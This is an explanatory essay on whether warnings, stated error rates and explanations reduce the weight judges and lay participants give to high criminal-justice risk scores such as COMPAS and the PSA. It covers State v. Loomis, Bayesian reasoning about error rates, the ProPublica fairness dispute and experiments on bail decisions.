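# Do warnings, error rates and explanations reduce the weight people give to high algorithmic risk scores?

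## Risk scores and the warning the Wisconsin court required

A risk score is a number or a category, such as "high", that a formula calculates from recorded facts about a person to estimate the likelihood of a later event. In criminal justice, the event is usually a new arrest, a new conviction or a missed court date. Officials who read the scores still make the decisions themselves. Many American judges see these scores when they decide whether to hold someone before trial or what sentence to impose. Parole boards and probation officers also use them, and some child-welfare agencies use similar scores to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

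Risk scores are sometimes wrong, and a high one can keep someone locked up for years. A common safeguard is to present the score with a caution about the tool's limits, its error rate, or the reasons for the result. This costs little, and it lets courts keep the tool while judges still make the decisions. But it works only if people read the added text and treat the score differently as a result.

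### Two tools and how they produce a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial tool with a public formula, used in deciding whether to release an arrested person until the case ends. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), researchers analysed 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions and chose the nine factors that best predicted problems after release. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), the initiative that now supports the tool, adds that only about half of those cases were usable. In the others, the data had gaps or the person had stayed in detention and so could not miss a court date. The nine factors, which do not include race, are age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, any other pending charge, past misdemeanor convictions, past felony convictions, past violent convictions, missed court dates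 in the last two years, older missed court dates, and any past sentence to incarceration.

The tables in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), are enough to work out a score by hand. For example, a 21-year-old man is arrested for a nonviolent offence. He has another charge pending, one old misdemeanor conviction, and one missed court date last year. For the risk of a new arrest, he gets two points for being under 23, three for the pending charge, one for the conviction and one for the missed date. His total is seven out of a possible thirteen, which converts to a 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. Without the pending charge, he would have four points and a score of 3. The PSA also gives him a separate score of 4 for missing court and a yes-or-no flag for violence, which is "no" in his case. If the arrest had been for a violent offence, he would have received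 two more points towards the flag, enough to change it to "yes". Each place that adopts the tool then writes a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release, which APPR's *How the PSA Works* calls a Release Conditions Matrix.

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial product of Northpointe (now Equivant). Its risk report shows three bars, each on a scale from one to ten, for pretrial risk, general recidivism and violent recidivism. The questionnaire behind it covers arrests, past sentences, how many of a person's friends have been arrested and how often the person has moved in the last year. The method for calculating the scores from the answers is a trade secret.

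Neither tool has much to do with what is now called artificial intelligence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and judges, that most risk instruments now in use seem to rest on classical statistics, and that outside attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest it computes something close to a weighted sum.

### From a probability to the word "high"

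A statistical model typically produces a probability, such as 35 percent. Somebody then has to decide whether that is low, medium or high, which cannot be determined from the data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold a normative matter, since a lower threshold flags more of the people who will reoffend but also more of those who will not.

Each bar on a COMPAS report shows a person's rank against a comparison population, in tenths. Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) sets the cut points for the risk scales at 1 to 4 for low, 5 to 7 for medium and 8 to 10 for high, because the high group falls in roughly the top third of the distribution. The guide leaves each agency to find its own "comfort levels" and notes that rural systems tend to tolerate less risk than urban ones. A "high" score therefore means high compared with other people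 in the system and doesn't give the probability of the predicted event.

Finding out how often people with a given score are rearrested requires a follow-up study. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) did one on the version of COMPAS that the state's probation departments used. In the lowest tenth of scores, 9.1 percent of people had a new arrest, compared with 64.1 percent in the highest tenth. By band, the rates were 16.9 percent for low, 32.7 percent for medium and 53.8 percent for high. Rearrest rates clearly rose with scores. But although the bar for a score of ten fills the whole chart, only about two in three people with that score were rearrested, and nearly half of those in the high band had no new arrest during the study.

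A false positive is a person whom the tool labels high risk but who does not go on to do what the tool is meant to predict, such as reoffend. A false negative is a person whom it labels low risk but who does. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that turn out right, and it can mislead when the predicted event is rare. If fewer than 5 percent of people reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will is more than 95 percent accurate but identifies none of the people who do.

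Researchers therefore prefer a measure called AUC, for "area under the curve", which does not depend on where the lines between bands are drawn. The AUC is the chance that a tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect the ranges from earlier systematic reviews. Six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, had values from 0.64 to 0.73. Nine tools used in sentencing ranged from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82, though in studies of more than 500 people the range was 0.57 to 0.75. The New York study found 0.71. These tools generally predict reoffending better than chance, but they still rank many pairs in the wrong order.

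AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. Calibration also matters. A tool is well calibrated if, for example, about 10 percent of the people it assigns a 10 percent risk have the event. In New York, the observed rates were close to the expected ones, but very few validation studies report calibration.

### State v. Loomis

The leading American decision on what a judge should know about a risk score is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in July 2016. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote for the court, and no justice dissented.

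Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five counts. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges: attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The other counts were "read in", meaning the judge could take them into account at sentencing. The judge received a presentence report with a COMPAS assessment attached, in which all three of Loomis's risk scores were high.

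That report already carried a warning that nobody should use the scores to decide how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the three high scores as factors in deciding the appropriate sentence. The trial judge, Scott Horne, told Loomis that the COMPAS assessment identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk tools. The two sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

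Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. At a hearing on that request, his expert, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about incarceration and that judges who used it that way ran a "tremendous risk" of overestimating an individual's risk. He said judges did not even know which state's population the tool compared a defendant with. Horne replied that he had used the scores to corroborate what he already thought, and that without them the sentence "would have been exactly the same."

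On appeal, Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process because the formula was secret, so he could not check the score's accuracy, because the score described a group rather than him, and because it took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, Bradley reasoned that Loomis could argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong, and could at least check the 21 questions and answers in the report, which included twelve earlier arrests and four new charges or arrests while on probation. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

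But the court limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score may be one factor in deciding whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community, but it may not be the "determinative factor", and the judge has to name other factors that independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to keep apart in practice, because a judge who concludes that a man is too dangerous to supervise in the community has usually concluded that he should go to prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a concurrence, writing that a court may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it.

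Alongside the limits came the cautions. In paragraph 66 the court ordered that every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment tell the judge four things:

1. Northpointe's claim of a trade secret has prevented disclosure of how the tool weighs factors and determines scores.
2. The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
3. Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk. (The court had in mind, among other work, an analysis of Florida data that found unequal error rates for black and white defendants, which Northpointe disputed.)
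4. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

Paragraph 74 also cautions that the scores, which rely on group data, can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. Bradley gives an example from the state's corrections department. A young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a record of failure on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. The department expected its own staff to disagree with the computed risk in about one case in ten because of circumstances the tool does not account for. The court expected judges to use similar discretion. The full written notice must also say that COMPAS was built for corrections staff and not for sentencing.

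### A prediction about judges

The court wrote that the cautions in the notice would help judges assess the tool's accuracy and "the appropriate weight to be given to the risk score." Later in the opinion, Bradley says more directly that the cautions are there in part to keep judges from giving the scores undue weight.

This is a claim about how people behave, and the court cited no test of it. The closest thing to support is a passage by the legal scholar Cecelia Klingele, who argued that officials are likely to misuse these tools unless someone makes them fully aware of the limits. She may well be right, but her argument doesn't show what officials do once they are aware. Researchers have since tested warnings of this kind in experiments.

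The case itself gives a small reason to doubt that warnings work. The presentence report included a warning that scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison, yet Horne mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation. The supreme court accepted his statement that they had made no difference, and found that he had given them "little or no weight". He may have been right, but a judge's later account of what he would have done without the scores is weak evidence either way, because he never sentenced Loomis without seeing them.

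None of the cautions gives a figure for how often the tool is wrong, and most don't indicate whether to adjust up or down. A judge who learns that the formula is secret has a reason to trust the score less, but no reason to think that this defendant's score is too high rather than too low. The notice is also the same for everyone with a COMPAS report, regardless of the score or the contents of the file. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the majority, would also have required judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She conceded that the court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had asked both sides at oral argument how it worked and got few answers, and the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

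Christopher Slobogin, then director of the criminal justice program at Vanderbilt Law School, called the ruling one of the most sophisticated that any court had given on risk tools, but he doubted its effect. He told ProPublica, which had published the Florida analysis, that all else equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence or a sentence without prison much less likely, whatever the court says about determinative factors. The reporter concluded that judges may find such instructions hard to follow.

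### Warnings, error rates and explanations

The Wisconsin notice is only one kind of information that can accompany a score. Judges learn quite different things from each kind, though people might call any of them an explanation.

A warning, like the Loomis cautions, states the limits of the tool, such as possible bias or a lack of local testing, without explaining the individual result. A stated error rate is how often the tool is wrong, overall or in one direction. One example that could be given to a judge is the New York study's finding that 46 of every 100 people in the high band had no new arrest. An explanation, in the strict sense, gives the reasons this person received this score. For the 21-year-old with the PSA score of 5, it would include the fact that three of his seven points come from a charge on which no court has yet convicted him. This is easy to supply because the PSA's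 weights are published. With COMPAS, a judge can see the answers used to calculate the score, but not how much each one contributed.

Does each of these lower the weight of a high score, meaning how much the score moves a judge's estimate or decision when all other information stays the same? And does it lower that weight in the cases where the score is wrong? A judge who reads a warning could discount every high score by the same amount. That would benefit the 46 people in the New York example who were not arrested again, but also the 54 who were. To do better, the judge has to discount the score more for the 46 than for the 54, and so needs something in the accompanying text or elsewhere in the file that helps tell them apart.

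## How much a stated error rate should change a decision

When a judge learns how often a tool is wrong, she may lower her estimate of a defendant's risk too little, too much or by about the right amount. Researchers can't tell which of these happened unless they know what the right amount is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, supplies it. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 30 percent risk is odds of 30 to 70. For a person with a high score:

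later odds = earlier odds × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

The true positive rate is the percentage of people who reoffend that the tool scored as high risk. The false positive rate is the same percentage for people who don't reoffend. If high scores are six times as common among people who reoffend as among people who don't, a high score multiplies the odds of reoffending by six.

### A worked case

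If 300 of 1,000 defendants will reoffend if released, and a tool gives a high score to 60 percent of them, it correctly flags 180 people. If its false positive rate is 10 percent, it also flags 70 of the 700 who won't reoffend. A high score then means a 72 percent risk, because 180 of the 250 people flagged will reoffend. If the false positive rate is 30 percent, the tool wrongly flags 210 people, and a high score means a 46 percent risk (180 of 390). The formula gives the same answers, since multiplying odds of 30 to 70 by six (60/10) gives a risk of 72 percent, and multiplying them by two (60/30) gives 46 percent.

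So a judge who assumed a false positive rate of 10 percent and then learns that it is 30 percent should lower her estimate from 72 percent to 46 percent. Her estimate should stay above the base rate of 30 percent, because a high score is still twice as common among people who reoffend as among people who don't. The score would carry no information only if the false positive rate were 60 percent, the same as the true positive rate.

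How much the judge should change her estimate depends on the error rate she had assumed. If she had already assumed 30 percent, she has no reason to change it, and if she had assumed 40 percent, she should raise it from 39 to 46 percent. An experimenter who states an error rate and sees no drop in the average estimate therefore needs to know what participants believed about the tool beforehand.

People can also easily misread the error rate itself. In the worked case, a high score has a 54 percent chance of being a mistake, but a reader can easily take the false positive rate of 30 percent to be that chance, and so assume that a person with a high score has a 70 percent chance of reoffending. Doctors make a similar error with medical tests, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains. If 1 percent of women screened have breast cancer, and a mammogram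 detects 80 percent of cancers and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy women, only about 7 percent of the women who test positive have the disease. Doctors asked for that number often answer 80 percent. This error is called base rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common the event was to begin with. Some researchers recommend stating such figures as counts of people, as in the 180 of 390 above.

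Overall accuracy is even less help. In the worked case with the 30 percent false positive rate, the tool is right about 67 percent of the defendants. A tool that flagged only 30 of the 300 reoffenders, along with 60 of the others, would also be right about 67 percent of them, but only 33 percent of the people it flagged would reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the Florida analysis behind the Wisconsin court's caution about minority offenders, reported that the score was correct in its predictions of violent reoffending only 20 percent of the time. That figure is the positive predictive value, the share of people flagged for violence who went on to reoffend violently. Counting everyone in the same table, including the people the tool correctly rated low, gives an accuracy of 70 percent. A report to a judge could truthfully contain either number, and the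 two would probably leave very different impressions of the tool.

The worked case starts from the general rate of 30 percent and assumes the judge knows nothing else about the defendant, but real judges also have the defendant's file. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what a judge goes on into recorded facts that the tool also uses, facts about the case that the tool doesn't have, and noise such as fatigue or the defendant's demeanour. If a judge raises her estimate because of a man's twelve earlier arrests, then raises it again because of a score based largely on those arrests, she counts them twice. She would do better to start from the general rate, apply the score, and then adjust for case facts the tool doesn't have.

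### Why the same disclosure can change one decision and not another

An unchanged decision does not prove that a judge ignored a disclosed error rate, because her estimate of the risk can fall and still be above the level at which she detains people. Suppose a judge detains anyone whose risk she puts above 40 percent. When she learns that the tool's false positive rate is 30 percent rather than 10, she correctly lowers her estimate for one man from 72 percent to 46, and still detains him. A colleague who detains only above 60 percent would make the same revision and release him.

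The threshold depends on how bad she thinks each kind of mistake is. If releasing someone who reoffends is as bad as detaining 1.5 people who wouldn't have, the threshold is 40 percent. In general, if it is as bad as detaining *k* such people, she should detain when the risk is above 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates of *k* from 2.6 to more than 15, which would put the threshold at 28 percent and at about 6 percent. A judge with either threshold would detain the man whether his estimated risk was 72 percent or 46 percent, and would detain the average defendant in the worked case before seeing any score. The error rate can change a decision only when the threshold lies between the two estimates.

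In some experiments, warnings have lowered people's estimates of risk without changing their bail decisions. This could happen because participants took the warning seriously but few of their estimates crossed the threshold for a different decision, or because they had decided for other reasons, such as the seriousness of the charge. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs both the estimate and the decision from each person, and preferably some cases near the threshold. Decisions on a scale, such as the amount of bail or the length of a sentence, are more sensitive because a lower estimate can change them without crossing a threshold.

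People may not have fixed thresholds. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which online participants read defendants' profiles, saw an algorithm's recommendation, and gave both a probability of rearrest and a yes-or-no prediction. No single rule connected the two answers. Participants also came closer to the best achievable result with their probabilities than with their yes-or-no predictions. So a participant's probability estimate does not reliably predict her yes-or-no answer, even when she has no punishment or deterrence to consider.

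### When the score is already a probability

The discussion so far concerns the label "high", which doesn't include an error rate, so the judge has to work out what it means. Suppose instead that the tool in the worked case prints "46 percent" on the report and is well calibrated, so that about 46 of every 100 people with that figure reoffend. The figure then already accounts for the false positives, who are the other 54.

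A judge who reads in the next line that the tool has a false positive rate of 30 percent shouldn't lower the 46 percent for that reason, because it already reflects the tool's errors. If she cuts it by 30 percent, to 32, and her threshold for detention is 40 percent, she releases someone whom she should have detained by her own standard. Adjusting a calibrated probability makes sense when she knows something relevant that the tool doesn't take into account, such as an injury that makes a repeat of the offence impossible.

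Calibration has to hold for the people in front of the judge, though. Percentages fitted to a national sample will be too high in Wisconsin if reoffending is rarer there, and too low if it is more common. The *Loomis* caution that nobody had completed a Wisconsin validation study is therefore a good reason to be less sure of any figure, but not to lower it. A tool can also be right on average and wrong for part of the population. ProPublica found that 61.2 percent of men with a high COMPAS score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 percent of women. A judge who applied the overall rate for the high band to a woman would overestimate her risk.

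Calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful. A tool that gave all 1,000 defendants in the worked case a 30 percent risk would be perfectly calibrated, but no judge could use it to decide whom to release.

When a judge sees only a label such as "high," she has to guess the rate it stands for, so stating the rate can help much more. In the New York study, 53.8 percent of people in the high band had a new arrest. A judge who took "high" to mean 80 percent should lower her estimate by about 26 points when she learns this, and one who took it to mean 40 percent should raise hers by about 14. The COMPAS bars show only a rank, so a judge could misread them in either direction.

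### The dispute over the Florida scores

ProPublica's data came from Broward County, where the sheriff's office used COMPAS mainly for decisions about pretrial release. The reporters compared the scores of 7,214 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 with their arrests over the next two years. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide says both get more attention from supervision agencies than low scores do.

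| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the middle two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to have had a low score. Northpointe replied by citing the last row, where a medium or high score meant roughly the same risk whatever the person's race. In its response, ProPublica accepted that this might satisfy the tool's customers, who are mainly judges, but argued that things look very different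 to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

Both sides calculated correctly, and Chouldechova showed why the two findings occur together. Her equation links the base rate *p* (the share of a group who reoffend), the positive predictive value (PPV), the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR, the share of reoffenders with a low score).

FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

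This equation is the odds form of Bayes' rule rearranged, since 1 − FNR is the true positive rate. Suppose 50 percent of one group and 40 percent of another reoffend, a high score means a 60 percent risk in both groups, and the tool flags 60 percent of the reoffenders in each. The false positive rate is then 40 percent in the first group and 27 percent in the second. The developer could equalize those rates only by letting a high score mean a different risk in each group or by missing a larger share of the reoffenders in one of them. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the tool never flags anyone who would not reoffend, and neither was true in Florida.

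ProPublica also calculated false positive rates using only high scores, which addresses some critics' objection that including medium scores set the threshold too low. The rates fell to 16 percent for black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, but the gap widened in relative terms.

A more damaging criticism is that ProPublica's data overstated the base rate. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in assembling the dataset inflated the overall share of people who reoffended from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds, but it does change the risk that a score implies. Across all defendants, a medium or high score was 1.94 times as common among people who reoffended as among people who didn't. With a base rate of 45.1 percent, that ratio implies that someone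 with such a score has a 61 percent risk of reoffending, which matches ProPublica's table. With a base rate of 36.2 percent, the risk is about 52 percent. A judge who detained people above 60 percent would detain this person under the first base rate and release them under the second, even though the tool's error rates are the same.

### What a general warning about bias leaves out

Suppose a judge in Wisconsin has read the caution about minority offenders, and the defendant is a black man with a high score. In the Florida data, 63 percent of black defendants with medium or high scores were arrested again, compared with 59 percent of white defendants with such scores. These figures don't support the caution's apparent suggestion that his true risk is lower than his score implies. If the judge wants to predict rearrest, marking down only black defendants would make her estimates less accurate.

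A score can also be biased in a way that would justify marking it down. COMPAS is checked against arrests, which depend on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who commits crimes. If police are more likely to arrest a black man than a white man for the same conduct, then a predicted risk of rearrest overstates the black man's risk of offending compared with the white man's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list biased historical records and measurement error among the ways such tools can go wrong. But the size of the correction would depend on the offence and the police force, and the caution includes no figure for it. The judge cannot infer one from the unequal error rates either, because Chouldechova's equation shows that those would appear even if arrests were a perfect record of crime.

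Unequal false positive rates are a better reason to change the consequences of a high score than to change how a judge interprets it. Chouldechova considers a policy in which everyone flagged as high risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. One group's average extra penalty is then the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in how often the tool flags the two groups. With ProPublica's rates, and penalties of zero and twelve months, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants who would not have. A legislature or a chief judge could reduce this disparity by making the consequences of a high score less severe, but a trial judge can hardly correct it by changing her estimate of one defendant's risk.

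So a judge can't work out from the caution whose score to adjust or by how much. By contrast, a notice that 48 percent of women and 61 percent of men with a high score reoffended within two years gives a specific rate for identifiable people, so a researcher could check whether judges had responded to it correctly.

### How researchers measure weight

The cleanest way to measure the weight of a score is to give randomly chosen participants the same case file with either a low or a high score and compare their estimates. Suppose the average estimate is 35 percent with the low score and 65 percent with the high one. If a warning lowers only the second figure, to 55, the weight of the score has fallen from 30 points to 20. If the warning lowers both figures by ten points, participants have become more lenient, but the weight of the score hasn't changed. Researchers who tested the warning only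 with high scores could not tell these results apart.

Many laboratory studies instead ask each person for an estimate, show the advice, and ask again. The raw shift is simple to report but depends on how far apart the first estimate and the advice were. Weight of advice corrects for this by dividing the shift by that distance:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

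Someone who starts at 30 percent, reads that the risk is 72 percent, and ends at 51 percent has a weight of advice of 0.5, having moved half of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) uses this measure because a participant whose final estimate is close to a model's prediction may have moved a long way towards it or started close to it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because it would require dividing by zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, dropped about 2 percent of answers for that reason. The advice must also be a number on the same scale as the estimate, so the measure can't be used when the advice is just the word "high".

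Bayes' rule shows how much a warning should change a person's estimate. If the person who started at 30 learns that the 72 was based on a false positive rate of 10 percent when the true rate is 30 percent, she should end at 46. Her weight of advice towards the 72 should then be 16 ÷ 42, or about 0.38, and a lower weight would be an overreaction to the warning.

People adjust how much they rely on advice when they are told how good its source is. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 48 percent of the way towards advice from sources described as good, 37 percent when the description was neutral, and 32 percent when it suggested poor quality. Whether the five-point drop from neutral to poor is too small depends on how bad the advice was and how good the participants'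 first guesses were, so we can't tell from pooled averages.

Psychologists use a related measure, the anchoring index, to study anchoring, the pull of a number seen earlier on a later estimate. One group sees a low number before estimating and another sees a high one. The index is the gap between the two groups' typical estimates divided by the gap between the two numbers. If the numbers are 20 and 80 and the typical estimates are 35 and 59, the index is 24 ÷ 60, or 0.4. In a classic anchoring experiment the number is arbitrary, so any index above zero is a mistake. But a risk score deserves some weight, so an index of 0.4 might be too high, too low or correct. Comparing studies is risky because some measure anchoring differently. *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* measures how far people move from their first estimate, as a percentage of that estimate. It found that this percentage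 grew as the anchor moved further away, then levelled off.

For yes-or-no decisions, the simplest measure is the switch fraction, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on advice from AI systems in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and point out that this share doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. About half of the studies therefore use a pair of measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of decisions people change when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share they keep when they were right at first and the advice was wrong. Ideally, both equal 1. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants, and 20 collected a decision before showing the advice. Judges normally get the score together with the file, so real cases usually have no first decision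 to compare with.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are also based on how each case turned out, which makes them awkward to use for decisions about risk. Suppose a judge detains anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 40 percent. She correctly estimates a man's risk at 46 percent, follows the algorithm's high score and detains him. If he would not have reoffended, her decision counts as over-reliance, even though it was the best one she could have made with what she knew.

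Guo and colleagues avoid this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the choice with the best expected result. They define reliance as how often people follow the tool when it disagrees with their first judgment. They split the shortfall from the ideal into reliance loss, which comes from following the tool too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a judge and a tool disagree about 100 defendants, and following the tool is the better choice for 40 of them. If the judge follows it 60 times, a warning that brings her down to 40 removes the reliance loss. But if following the tool is the better choice in only 20 of those 40 cases, she still has a large discrimination loss, which a general warning gives her no way to reduce.

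Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment with law-school admission questions. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, as the original researchers had suspected, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, and none of the explanations shown to participants reduced that loss significantly. The main calculation probably overstates the loss from such misjudgments, because it lets the ideal decision-maker learn from the same data on which it is tested. A more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

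## Experiments that attached warnings to recidivism scores

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) is the closest test so far of the warnings that the Wisconsin court ordered in *Loomis* (2016). The researchers showed American lay people the details of past defendants and a machine's prediction about each one, and tested the effect of adding the warnings. The warnings changed people's estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not their decisions about bail.

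### The court's warnings and six variations

The experiment had 878 participants with jury experience, according to Max Planck Law's summary of *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. The fifty cases were real, and the researchers knew which defendants had reoffended in the following two years. Participants estimated how likely a defendant was to reoffend, said how confident they were, and decided whether to grant bail. In the basic version, they decided first without the machine's prediction and then again with it.

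The court's warnings changed participants' estimates and confidence, but they did not affect who got bail or make participants better at identifying which defendants would reoffend. The second failure is more serious for a safeguard. The warnings did not lead participants to release more of the defendants the algorithm had wrongly flagged and fewer of those it had wrongly cleared, which could have done some good even if the total number granted bail stayed the same.

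Engel and Grgić-Hlača then varied the experiment in several ways, in case its design had hidden an effect. One variation put the court's cautions into plain words instead of legal language. Another added information about the low accuracy of the machine's predictions, because the cautions mention criticisms of the tool without indicating how serious they are. Neither variation substantially changed the results.

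The null result for accuracy information is harder to interpret than the one for plain language, because a tool's overall accuracy doesn't show how often people with high scores reoffend. The result shows that a general statement of low accuracy adds little to the court's warnings, but people might still respond to the reoffending rate among those with high scores.

Another possibility was that participants stuck to decisions they had already made. Someone who has denied bail before seeing the algorithm's prediction may not want to reverse that decision, despite the warning. Judges usually receive the score together with the rest of the file, so the researchers stopped asking participants for a decision before showing them the prediction. The court's warnings still did not change bail decisions. Including more defendants who had committed violent crimes made no difference either, whether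 the predictions were of reoffending in general or of violent reoffending.

Only the last two variations affected decisions. In one, participants received feedback and an incentive to be right, which had a small and "weakly significant" effect. Economists normally use that phrase when chance alone would produce a result at least that large between 5 and 10 percent of the time. The other variation added strong graphical warnings to the feedback and incentive. Participants then followed the machine's advice less often, and the effect was significant at the usual 5 percent level. But they departed from the advice more in cases where it was more accurate.

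### Why a stronger warning might backfire

Participants could have produced this result without misunderstanding anything. Suppose a woman thinks that each of two men has a 50 percent chance of reoffending, and she usually moves halfway from her own estimate towards the algorithm's. The algorithm gives 90 percent for the first man and 60 percent for the second, so her final estimates are 70 and 55 percent. After a forceful warning, she moves only a quarter of the way, which gives 60 and 52.5 percent. She has applied the same discount to both predictions, but her estimate has fallen by 10 percentage points for the first man and 2.5 for the second.

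Suppose a tool gives one defendant a 90 percent chance of reoffending and another 60 percent, and a warning leads a judge to lower the first estimate more than the second. If the tool is any good, people scored at 90 percent reoffend more often than people scored at 60, so the warning has most reduced the prediction that was more likely to be right. If the judge denies bail above 65 percent and her estimate for the first defendant falls below that, his is the only decision that changes. Engel and Grgić-Hlača's participants may have responded differently, but a discount that ignores the individual case can easily reduce the tool's best predictions the most.

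This finding could also be due to chance. If warnings had no effect and researchers ran seven independent tests, there would be about a 30 percent chance of at least one result being significant at the 5 percent level. Feedback and incentives also had an effect without the graphics, though a weaker one. This makes a pure fluke less likely, but it also means that the graphics can't explain the whole effect. A court could not easily copy the feedback and incentives, because judges seldom learn how a case turned out and nobody pays them for correct predictions.

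The warnings that a court could adopt immediately, in the official wording or a plainer one, did not change decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that the Wisconsin court was wrong to rely on human oversight, because judicial discretion and a list of concerns eased the court's own worries about COMPAS without reducing the harm the tool could do. Engel and Grgić-Hlača's results support this argument about the list, but they can't settle whether it holds for discretion in general.

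### Two experiments on Mechanical Turk

Another pair of experiments, run two years earlier, used participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Neither experiment tested whether disclaimers reduce the influence of a score, although the results are often taken as evidence that they don't.

In the first experiment, 225 U.S. workers read short profiles of 40 black and white defendants from the Florida data that ProPublica used. Each profile gave the defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal record. A third of the workers saw only the profiles, a third also saw each defendant's COMPAS score, and a third saw the score with a disclaimer beneath it. The disclaimer was the one-sentence caution about minority offenders from the Wisconsin notice. Workers rated each defendant's risk and predicted whether he or she would commit another crime within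 two years. They earned a dollar, plus two more if they got over 65 percent of the predictions right.

| What workers saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 54.2% |
| Profile and COMPAS score | 51.0% |
| Profile, COMPAS score and disclaimer | 53.5% |

COMPAS itself was right 65.0 percent of the time. Neither the score nor the disclaimer made a statistically significant difference to the workers' accuracy.

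Accuracy shows very little about how much weight workers give the score, though. When a worker and COMPAS disagree about whether a man will reoffend, one of them has to be right. If COMPAS is right in half of their disagreements, a worker who always defers to it will be exactly as accurate as one who never does. COMPAS did better than that here, so workers who copied all its predictions would have been about 11 percentage points more accurate. But the workers who saw the score were no more accurate than those who didn't. A disclaimer could have halved the score's influence without any visible change in these figures.

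The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect on accuracy. The disclaimer group was 2.5 points more accurate than the group that saw the score alone (p = 0.149), which implies a margin of error of roughly 3.4 points. So the disclaimer might have made workers almost a point less accurate or nearly six points more accurate, and six points is more than half the gap between unaided workers and COMPAS.

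Scores can help lay people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm.

The workers' comments are more informative about the disclaimer than their accuracy is. When asked how they had used the scores, some said they had ignored them, some had relied on them heavily, some had started from the score and adjusted, and some had used it to check their own view. Nobody mentioned the disclaimer. They may have read it and forgotten it, or skimmed past it, as people often do with such text. A judge who sees the same notice in every COMPAS report has even less reason to keep reading it.

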